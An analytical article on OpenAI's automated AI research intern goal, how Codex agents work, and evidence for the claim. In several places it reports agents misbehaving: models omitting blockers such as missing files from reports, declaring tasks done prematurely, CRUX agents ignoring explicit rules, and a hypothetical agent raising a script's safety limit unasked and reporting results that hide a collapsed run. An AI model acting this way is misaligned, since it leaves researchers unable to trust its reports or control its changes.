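# OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher, and the coding agents meant to lead to it

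## What OpenAI promised, and how the wording changed

In October 2025 the leaders of OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, set two goals for automating AI research. They wanted an AI system that could serve as a research intern by September 2026, and one that could do the job of an AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had reached the first goal. Whether it had depends a good deal on what "research intern" means, and OpenAI described both goals differently at different times.

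Most of the statements come from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist since 2024. Pachocki joined in 2017 after a career in theoretical computer science, according to an AiNews profile, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist*. In his blog post *Jakub and Szymon*, Altman (2025) credits Pachocki and a colleague, Szymon Sidor, with leading the main training run of GPT-4 and with some of the first ideas behind reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

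### The basic terms

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. A coding agent reads, writes, runs and corrects computer code, and OpenAI calls its family of coding agents Codex. Developers train such systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, a grader (often another program) scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

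A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in ten minutes, but it fails on half of such tasks.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) divides AI alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to do what someone asked of it. Value alignment is whether it holds to good principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is new to it. An agent that breaks into another company's server to finish an assigned job arguably shows goal alignment but not value alignment.

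Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems improve the next AI systems while people do less and less of the work. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's September 2026 announcement used the abbreviation without spelling it out, and he suspected that RSI was becoming the company's new "AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people in many fields, though each laboratory seems to define it differently.

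### Altman's predictions before the goal

OpenAI's definition of the intern is very close to a description of a software engineering agent that Altman had published nineteen months earlier, with "researcher" in place of "software engineer". In his essay *Three Observations*, published on 9 February 2025, he asked readers to imagine an agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would not have the biggest new ideas, would need a lot of supervision, and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He called it a junior coworker and asked readers to imagine a million of them.

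In May 2025, Altman spoke at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia, which published the conversation as *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025). He expected 2025 to be the year of agents, especially coding agents. He expected AI to begin discovering new things in 2026 and robots to start to matter economically in 2027. He would not say how much of OpenAI's code AI was writing, because he thought counting lines was an "insane" way to measure it, but he said AI was writing "the parts that actually matter". He also said that OpenAI had no master plan, and that he had never seen people who work backwards from a grand strategy succeed on a massive scale. Five months later, he announced a goal with a date more than two years away.

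The June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* gives the same sequence of years, with more hedging for the later ones: agents had arrived, systems with novel insights would "likely" come in 2026, and robots "may" come in 2027. Altman added that scientists were already telling OpenAI that AI made them two or three times as productive, and that the most significant use of this gain was to do AI research faster. If a decade of research fitted into a year, or a month, he wrote, progress would obviously look quite different. He granted that using AI tools to build better AI is not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided, but called this use of the tools "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

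The forecast about coding agents held up. Pachocki said that by the spring of 2026, OpenAI was using Codex for most of its coding. But the forecasts were about the whole field, and nobody at OpenAI would have been held accountable if they had been wrong.

### The livestream of 28 October 2025

That changed on the day OpenAI announced its new corporate structure, in which a nonprofit foundation controls a public benefit corporation. Altman, Pachocki and Zaremba (2025), in *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*, used the occasion to disclose internal research goals as well. (Wojciech Zaremba is a co-founder of the company.)

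Pachocki said current models had a time horizon of about five hours, meaning they could do tasks that take people that long. As evidence, he pointed to models that match the best human contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. He expected the horizon to keep growing quickly, partly through better algorithms and partly because models could use far more computing power to think about a single problem. For a problem that really matters, such as a scientific breakthrough, he thought it would be reasonable to use entire data centers. On that basis, OpenAI was planning for "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026. By March 2028, it wanted a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. He also called this system a "fully automated AI researcher".

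The five-hour figure deserves some suspicion. It probably comes from the Olympiad, where contestants sit for five hours on each of two days. Contest problems are self-contained, and a program can check the answers, which is true of little ordinary research. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* gives only "more than an hour" for software tasks. Both estimates may be right for different kinds of work, but they imply different amounts of improvement needed to reach the intern.

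Pachocki said that the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman added that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". The next day Altman summarised the plan in a post on the social network X (reproduced in *automated research*, Kellogg 2025). He described the intern as "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the specialised chips that do most of the computation in AI. He warned that "We may totally fail at this goal", but thought the public should know about it anyway, given what success could mean. The GPU figure could describe one system thinking very hard about one problem or a very large number of copies each working on something small, which would be quite different achievements.

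A viewer asked when AGI would arrive. Pachocki answered that people would probably look back on these years as the transition, without being able to identify a single moment when it happened. Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded". He found it more useful to aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. This is a good reason to prefer the new goal, provided that OpenAI does define it.

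The Information, a technology news site, wrote that the surprising part was how precise the dates were. An AI that conducts research to improve itself had long been the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

### Five wordings of two milestones

Pachocki and Altman returned to the goals several times before the first date arrived. In March 2026 Pachocki gave *MIT Technology Review* an interview, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. In April the podcast *Unsupervised Learning* published a long conversation with him, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). In June he and Altman published a joint plan, "Built to benefit everyone", which the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) covered in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026). The September announcement is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

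| When | Research intern, due September 2026 | Automated AI researcher, due March 2028 | Effect on the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025, livestream | Interns that "can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a lot of computing power | "Capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects"; "fully automated" | Starting point |
| March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* | AI does over a weekend experiments that once cost Pachocki a week of coding | Pachocki would not yet let AI "design the whole thing" | Clearer for both: examples of what works and what is missing |
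| April 2026, *Unsupervised Learning* | Carries out a specific technical idea that a person supplies | Works mostly alone for longer, from a less specific task | Clearer for both |
| June 2026, joint plan | – | AI may do a considerable part of the research together with OpenAI's staff | Easier |
| September 2026, *Research acceleration* | "Well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment | Intern: clearer about length, easier about results. Researcher: easier than in October |

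The April conversation is the most helpful of these because the host asked Pachocki how he would know that the intern had arrived. He distinguished the intern from the researcher by how long the system works mostly on its own "or the specificity of the task". He did not expect that anyone in 2026 could tell a system to improve the models or solve alignment and have it succeed. But he thought OpenAI already had the pieces of a system that could carry out a particular idea for improving a model or running an evaluation differently, and mostly needed to put them together.

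Two invented tasks show the gap. Suppose a researcher suspects that a coding test underrates a new model because the automatic grader rejects some correct answers. The researcher could ask the intern to rerun 500 specific problems with a second grader, list every case where the two graders disagree, and report how much the score changes. Here the researcher has supplied the suspicion, the method and the quantity to report. The agent has to write the code, launch the runs, fix whatever crashes and count correctly, which might take a skilled human two or three days.

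The researcher's version would be, "Our test scores no longer predict how useful the models are. Find out why and fix it." The agent has to come up with the suspicion about the grader on its own and weigh it against a dozen other explanations (maybe the problems leaked into the training data, or users want something the tests don't measure). It has to design the experiments, drop the unproductive ones, and decide what would count as fixed. This could take months, and for much of that time nobody could tell whether the work was going well.

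Some long tasks are not vague, such as monitoring four hundred fully specified training runs for three weeks. Deciding which of three ideas to drop is vague but might take only an afternoon. Pachocki thinks that length and vagueness mostly go together in serious problems. He said that even when everyone agrees on what a solution would look like, it is quite unclear what to do on the first day of a problem that takes a year. That seems right for research, but it also means that one can't infer much from a task's length without knowing who made the decisions along the way.

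### What changed for the intern

The October wording required the agent to make OpenAI's researchers meaningfully faster. That standard is awkward to measure but demanding. An agent could finish every task it received and still fail if checking its work took as long as doing the work by hand. The September definition instead describes the agent's own abilities. OpenAI reports faster research separately, as a broader impression shared by many of its staff and consistent with its data. OpenAI also dropped the chip count from the definition, although it was never clear what that count was supposed to establish.

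The new wording instead gives a task length. If "a few days" means three working days of eight hours, that is 24 hours, nearly five times what Pachocki claimed for the models of October 2025. This is a harder test than the half-day errands someone might have expected an intern to handle. But tasks of this length are introduced only by the word "including", and the definition sets no minimum share of them, no success rate, and no limit on interventions, the points at which a person has to steer the agent during a task.

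Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the target, defined it, measured the result and announced it. It also points out that the claim is limited to well-defined tasks, with a human steering, on a scale of days rather than months. Both points are fair. But Pachocki had publicly described a similarly narrow goal five months earlier, when he talked about a person supplying specific ideas, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI narrowed its definition at the last minute to fit what it had.

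Before the deadline, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Most people probably understood the original promise as a comparison with actual interns, but neither the October wording nor the September wording includes one.

### What changed for the researcher

OpenAI has replaced "fully automated" and "autonomously" with "under human supervision". How much easier this makes the 2028 goal depends on how closely the system must be supervised. A system that could work alone for weeks, as a doctoral student does under a professor, could still satisfy the October wording. If a supervisor had to step in every few hours, the system would be more like an intern with longer assignments than a researcher. OpenAI has not said which level of supervision it means.

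The motive for the change looks more like caution than lowered expectations. In *An Alien Mind*, published on the same day as the announcement, Pachocki writes that the core challenge "is not 'getting there'" but getting there in a way that keeps people part of the process. He strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki also called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. He would be unlikely to write like that if he thought the 2028 system was slipping out of reach. Still, whatever the motive, a system could pass the September wording and fail the October one.

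The June version is weaker still. According to 新智元, Altman and Pachocki believed that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a considerable part of the research together with OpenAI's own researchers. On a generous reading, this was already nearly true in April 2026, because writing code is a considerable part of AI research and Codex was writing most of OpenAI's code.

Altman had said in October that OpenAI would define a true automated researcher. OpenAI defined the intern on the day it declared that goal met. For the researcher, none of the wordings in the table specifies how many weeks or months a task should take, or how vague an instruction the system must be able to handle.

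## How Codex works and what it has delivered

The agents that OpenAI hopes to turn into researchers are still mostly coding agents, and the company uses the name Codex for several parts of them. Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer whom Willison quotes, divides Codex into a model, a harness and surfaces. The model is the neural network that produces text. The harness is the program around the model, which supplies instructions and tools and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Surfaces are where people use the agent, such as a command line, a code editor or an app. Chua also confirmed that OpenAI trains its Codex models with this harness. A good result from Codex therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and the same model might do worse in another company's harness.

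### The loop

Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* what happens after someone types a task. The harness adds the task to the end of a prompt that already contains OpenAI's general instructions, a list of tools, any guidance the user has written, and a description of which folders the agent may change and whether it has network access. The model then either writes a final message or requests a tool call, such as a command that opens a file. If it requests a call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model writes its final message and control returns to the user.

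Reading code, editing it and testing it all work this way. When a test fails, the error message becomes part of the next prompt, and the model can use it to try something else. The model also has a tool for writing and updating a plan. The loop stops when the model writes a closing message, whether or not the task is done.

The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files they can change and whether they can reach the internet. Bolin points out that these limits cover only Codex's own command tool. Any other tools a user connects have to enforce their own limits.

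### A small experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small language model would learn better with a higher learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. She asks Codex to compare the current rate, 0.0003, with 0.0006. It should train three copies at each rate, because results vary by chance, and report the loss, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). With invented numbers, the work might go like this:

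1. The agent searches the project, finds the learning rate in a settings file and reads the training script that uses it.
2. It writes a plan: change the setting, try a very short run, launch the six full runs and collect the losses.
3. It edits the file and starts the short run. The script stops with an error, because it refuses any rate above 0.0005.
4. The agent reads the error, finds the line with the limit, raises the limit and tries again. The short run now works.
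5. It launches the six full runs and checks their logs from time to time.
6. The runs at the old rate finish with losses of 3.42, 3.45 and 3.42. Two runs at the new rate finish at 3.37 and 3.39. In the third, the loss shoots up halfway through and never recovers.
7. The agent writes its report and submits the edited files as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before they merge it into the project.

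A careful colleague might have asked about the limit before raising it, since somebody probably put it there for a reason. The bigger danger is that the report could mislead the researcher. The average loss is 3.43 at the old rate and 3.38 for the two runs that finished at the new rate. "The higher rate lowers the loss by 0.05" would be accurate for those two runs, but the researcher needs to know that one run in three collapsed, particularly if she is about to use the same rate in a training run that costs a thousand times as much.

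### Long runs and many agents

A model has no memory between queries, so the harness sends the whole conversation again each time. If each of 100 tool calls adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the harness sends about five million tokens in total, although only 100,000 are new. OpenAI avoids most of the repeated computation by storing the work already done on the earlier part of the prompt. It can reuse this work only if that part stays exactly the same. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented this reuse.

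The context window also sets a hard limit on how much text a model can handle in one query. When a conversation nears this limit, Codex compacts the history, replacing it with a much shorter version. At first, users had to start this by hand, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. By January 2026, Codex was doing it automatically, and the shorter version included an encrypted item. Bolin says this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, but users can't read it to see what it kept.

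Compaction loses some details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the company's September 2026 flagship model, says these can include the reason a fix failed. In the learning-rate experiment, the agent might forget that it had raised the limit. With the new model, OpenAI therefore began letting Codex keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows, including old test results. The feature was experimental at launch.

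People can also run several sessions at once if each has its own copy of the code. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, two members of that team describe a cloud agent that works in its own environment for up to 30 minutes and returns a complete pull request. An agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that has its own context window and reports back. For example, a subagent could watch the six training runs while the main agent prepares the analysis. This saves space in the main agent's context window, but it adds another report that might leave something out.

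### From completing code to running projects

OpenAI first used the name Codex in 2021, for a model that completed programmers' code and powered the assistant GitHub Copilot. The current product began as a command-line tool in April 2025, and a cloud agent followed in May. In September, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained to work as a coding agent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), published on 18 December, attributes better performance on long tasks to compaction. In the first week of February 2026, OpenAI released a Mac app for managing several agents at once (TechBriefly, 2026), and then GPT-5.3-Codex.

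That model scored 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair and development, up from its predecessor's 56.4%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at the command line, the score rose from 64.0% to 77.3%. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of desktop programs, it rose from 38.2% to 64.7%. The gains were mostly in operating a computer, a skill a research assistant needs about as much as coding.

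The current models, released in November 2026, are general-purpose models that also run in Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Within OpenAI, agents' token use grew about 22-fold in the six months before July 2026, although the company concedes that such figures don't directly measure research progress.

### A million lines of code

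*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what Codex can do over months. In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI began building an internal software product and decided that people would write none of the code. Five months later, the project had about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team had grown from three engineers to seven. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product.

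Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames more on Codex's lack of tools and information than on the model. One very long instruction file didn't help, because it left too little room for the task and soon went out of date, so the team replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that pointed to other documents. The team also gave Codex a separate running copy of the product for each change, so it could click through the interface, read the logs and see whether a fix had worked. Other programs enforced rules about how parts of the code could depend on each other, and their error messages included instructions for fixing violations. Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

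The agents also copied whatever they found in the project, including bad practices. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what Lopopolo calls "AI slop". Later it wrote down its preferences as rules and scheduled Codex agents to search for violations.

People set the priorities and checked outcomes, but they didn't have to review pull requests before they were merged, and other agents did most of the reviewing. People could hardly have reviewed all the code at this scale, since a million lines in about 107 working days is more than 9,000 lines a day, not counting code that the agents wrote and later replaced. The commentary *Harness Engineering*, on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not eliminate it. It is hard to know where that is when people leave most of the code unread.

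Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. He had no second team to compare with, and he doesn't report defect counts or computing costs. The number of lines is a poor measure of the product's value. He acknowledges that the results depend on this project's tools and that nobody yet knows how well such a codebase stays coherent over years.

When a test failed intermittently, the team often reran it, because a mistake was easy to correct later. That may be sensible for an internal app, but in research, an agent that repeated an experiment until it worked and reported only the last attempt would produce false findings.

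### Codex in the making of new models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls the model "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's staff used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Codex monitored the training run, proposed fixes and built applications for comparing the model's behaviour with that of earlier models. Engineers also used it to find bugs in the harness, and during the launch it adjusted the number of GPUs as traffic changed. OpenAI doesn't say that the model chose its own design, training data or training goals.

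In one example, a researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex was getting done per turn. The model wrote simple text-matching programs to count things like clarifying questions and positive replies, ran them over the session logs and wrote a report. According to the report, users were happier and the agent was making more progress. This is useful work, and quite close to what one would ask of an intern. But the model was assessing itself with measures it had invented, so somebody should have checked a sample of the logs by hand.

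The July 2026 claim was that GPT-5.6 Sol had done a larger job by post-training Luna, a smaller model in the same family. In post-training, developers train a model for particular skills and behaviours after it has learned from a huge body of text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher used a "fairly under-specified prompt" in Codex to tell Sol to find the right training settings, choose suitable GPUs, launch the training script and verify that everything was running properly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said in the launch presentation that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that the automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

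Her colleague Jason Liu then added that most of the settings already existed, because OpenAI had used them to post-train Sol itself. Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model and run the job. Liu still thought this was a huge deal, since the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

Both can be right about the time saved, but in Liu's account the task was much closer to the learning-rate experiment than to open-ended research. People had already worked out a method, and the agent had to make it work under new conditions. That fits OpenAI's definition of the intern fairly well, but it is weak evidence about the 2028 researcher, which would have to work out the method itself. It would also help to know how often a person stepped in and how Luna compared with a version that people had post-trained.

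OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that neither Sol nor Luna reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, one of the risk categories the company tracks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released four months later, was the first model OpenAI released to the public that did reach it.

### More code, but how much more software?

OpenAI says its researchers each produced more pull requests and ran more experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, The Decoder reported. Neither count measures how much more work they finished, because writing code is only part of the job. If coding takes a quarter of the time on a project and becomes ten times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole project goes only about 1.3 times as fast. Lopopolo's team found that once Codex was producing code quickly, the engineers' capacity to check it became the bottleneck.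 In research, someone also has to choose the experiments and decide whether to believe the results, so a large rise in experiments could produce a much smaller rise in findings.

### Obstacles missing from the report

Checking takes even longer if the agent's account of its work is incomplete. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception." OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, but customers who run the models in another harness would have to add such instructions themselves.

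Some early testers also saw the models get stuck in unproductive loops or declare tasks finished too early, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI thought that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Altman, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), acknowledged there was more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

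When a coding agent doesn't mention a missing file, the omission is often a nuisance that the programmer discovers when the program fails. But an experiment can produce a plausible number without the file. If the agent in the learning-rate example had trained on half the data because the rest was missing, and hadn't said so, the losses would still have looked normal, and the researcher would have had to read the logs to find out.

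## How to check whether the research intern exists

OpenAI wrote that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements", but it didn't say what results would count as reaching it. Anyone checking the claim has to start with the definition, which says the intern must be able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

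Agents that are bad at choosing research questions could still be interns, since a person is supposed to choose the question. An agent that finishes thousands of half-hour tasks might never manage a three-day one. "Human direction" is harder to define, because it covers both a researcher who writes one page of instructions and one who corrects the agent every twenty minutes. A fair test might be whether the agent finishes most three-day tasks while a person spends no more than two or three hours on instructions, steering and checking. Those numbers are only a suggestion.

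### Money, hours and experiments

OpenAI published one set of figures with its announcement and another on 18 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarise the second set.

| Measure | Earlier figure | October 2026 | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
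| Agent use per day, median researcher | More than $600 (August) | $2,400 | Resources |
| Agent use per day, 90th percentile | More than $7,000 (August) | $23,000 | Resources |
| Agent-workdays per day of human work | 3.1 (August) | 5.7 | Resources |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since January 2025 (August) | – | Activity |
| Success without intervention, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% | Results |
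| Success without intervention, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% | Results |

The dollar figures use API list prices, which outside customers pay to run the models from their own programs. They show that researchers want to use the agents, or at least are free to. The rise since August partly reflects more work, but according to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that switching to more expensive models or changing the harness can also raise the figure. "Researcher" means anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

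An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. August's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday therefore equal 24.8 hours, or about one agent running round the clock for each human workday. By October it was nearly two. The figure measures only how long the agents ran, so Kahn was mistaken when he wrote in *Fortune* that agents were producing more than three days of "research output" for every day people worked. An agent that runs all night adds the same number of hours whether or not it fixes the bug. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same jobs, the figure would fall by half.

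Experiments and code are a step closer to research. But OpenAI points out that its available computing power also grew a lot after the start of 2025, so people could have run more experiments without any help from agents. I would put more weight on a humbler piece of evidence, except that it is hard to

 quantify. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main technical support channel fell too, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. Apparently the agents were giving answers good enough that people stopped asking each other.

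### Who makes the decisions

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by the kind of work involved. It used a taxonomy from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which divides AI research and development into six phases. The learning-rate experiment in the previous section passes through all of them:

1. Decide: the researcher judges that the learning rate is worth studying.
2. Design: she chooses two rates and three copies at each.
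3. Build: the agent edits the settings file.
4. Run: it launches the six training runs and watches them.
5. Analyse: it compares the losses.
6. Communicate: it writes the report.

In January 2026 the agents' output was mostly code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. That is compatible with having an intern, whose supervisor does the planning. It is a serious gap for the 2028 researcher, because a system that never decides what to try next can't deliver a large project mostly on its own.

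OpenAI's measure probably understates the agents' part in planning because it counts tokens. A decision such as "drop the second idea" takes a handful of tokens, while the code for that idea might take fifty thousand. Anthropic, a rival AI company, instead weights tasks by how long they would take a human. The Rundown AI reports that, by this measure, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic's weighting is better than a token count, although its index has the weakness that Claude supplied some of the ratings.

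OpenAI also interviewed its own staff, who credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later. They still complained about the agents' research judgment, but one researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

### How often the agents succeed

Success at assigned tasks is the most direct evidence of whether an agent meets the definition. For the September figures, OpenAI randomly sampled 2% of conversations from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

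Success rates generally rose over those months, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one intervention. The November figures count only successes without intervention, and by that measure agents completed 35% of tasks in that band by October. However, the definition refers to days, and neither the text of the September post nor the two news reports on the November update give a success rate for tasks longer than eight hours.

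A three-day task contains about four six-hour stretches, which allows a rough estimate of how often the agent would finish such a task. If it had an independent 35% chance of getting through each stretch, it would finish about 1.5% of three-day tasks alone. That estimate is too low, because an agent that gets through the first stretch probably has a task that suits it. If the four stretches always succeeded or failed together, the rate would be 35%. The rate could be much higher if a person corrected mistakes between stretches, which the definition allows. So the claim depends on how much people correct the agent during three-day tasks, which is the number OpenAI most needs to publish.

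The improvement since March is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. According to EconoTimes, from August to mid-October agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. If a team gave its agents equal numbers of both, the overall success rate would be 52%. If the team then shifted to 70% monitoring, the rate would rise to 63%, even if the agents had not improved at either kind of task.

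An agent with a low success rate can still be useful. Suppose a six-hour task takes a researcher half an hour to explain to the agent and half an hour to check. If the agent succeeds 35% of the time and she does the work herself after a failure, she spends 4.9 hours on average (1 + 0.65 × 6). But if checking takes two hours, the average is 6.4 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. Both averages assume that she notices every failure. The classifier might miss one too if the agent doesn't report that a file is missing.

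### OpenAI holds the data

Gear Live's objection that OpenAI graded itself matters most here, because outsiders can't inspect the sessions that OpenAI's classifier judged. OpenAI's documentation also has gaps. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card for GPT-5.6 doesn't mention Sol's part in post-training Luna.

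OpenAI itself gives several of the reasons for doubt. It calls its measurements preliminary and expects overall progress to lag behind the usage figures because of bottlenecks, perhaps including computing power.

Staff opinion supports OpenAI's case. In its survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, though the question was hypothetical. Noam Brown also prefers GPT-5.6 to a human intern. He knows the work far better than any outsider, but he works for the company that sells the model, and he didn't publish a list of the tasks.

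An outside audit is possible, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed when it examined Anthropic. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take part of this on trust too.

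There is another explanation for that speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, argues that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold acceleration in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and agents weren't good enough to help much. Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning a year later. An auditor of OpenAI would have to separate such gains from those due to agents.

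### Six days on an open question

Kirgis and colleagues ran the most relevant outside experiment as part of a project called CRUX. In most tests of AI's ability to do research, an agent tries to improve a score that a program can compute. In others, people submit AI-written papers to academic conferences, where reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

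The CRUX team instead took the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked agents to answer them. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw, with six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credit, and open internet access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

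They gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas resembled the original authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. The agents also requested dozens of AI reviews of their drafts, none of which recommended acceptance, and responded mostly by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

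The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the harness doesn't explain them. Two papers are a very small sample, though. The graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach. OpenAI has released stronger models since July.

The study doesn't refute the intern, because its questions were open-ended and so tested something closer to the 2028 researcher. The agents' success with several days of engineering supports OpenAI's narrower claim. But they also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. That failure counts against the intern, because a system that works under human direction has to keep following directions even on the sixth day of a project.

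### What METR's trends add

METR's time horizons are evidence about task length, though they may not settle the question. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, a little over three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

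But on OpenAI's real work, agents working alone completed only 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. Their horizon there was around three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. The difference probably comes from the tasks. METR needs jobs that a stranger can understand from the instructions and a grader can score, while a task inside OpenAI may depend on an undocumented tool or a conversation from last week. People are also slower in unfamiliar code, so a job that takes a skilled outsider three days might take an insider one day. The OpenAI number seems more relevant for judging the intern, even though METR's is cleaner.

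METR has also analysed OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing these figures despite the real disadvantage to itself. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

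This could be what research acceleration looks like, but it doesn't show who or what caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of mostly human research produced results all at once in a model known as Spud, around March 2026. The timing fits, although gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation.

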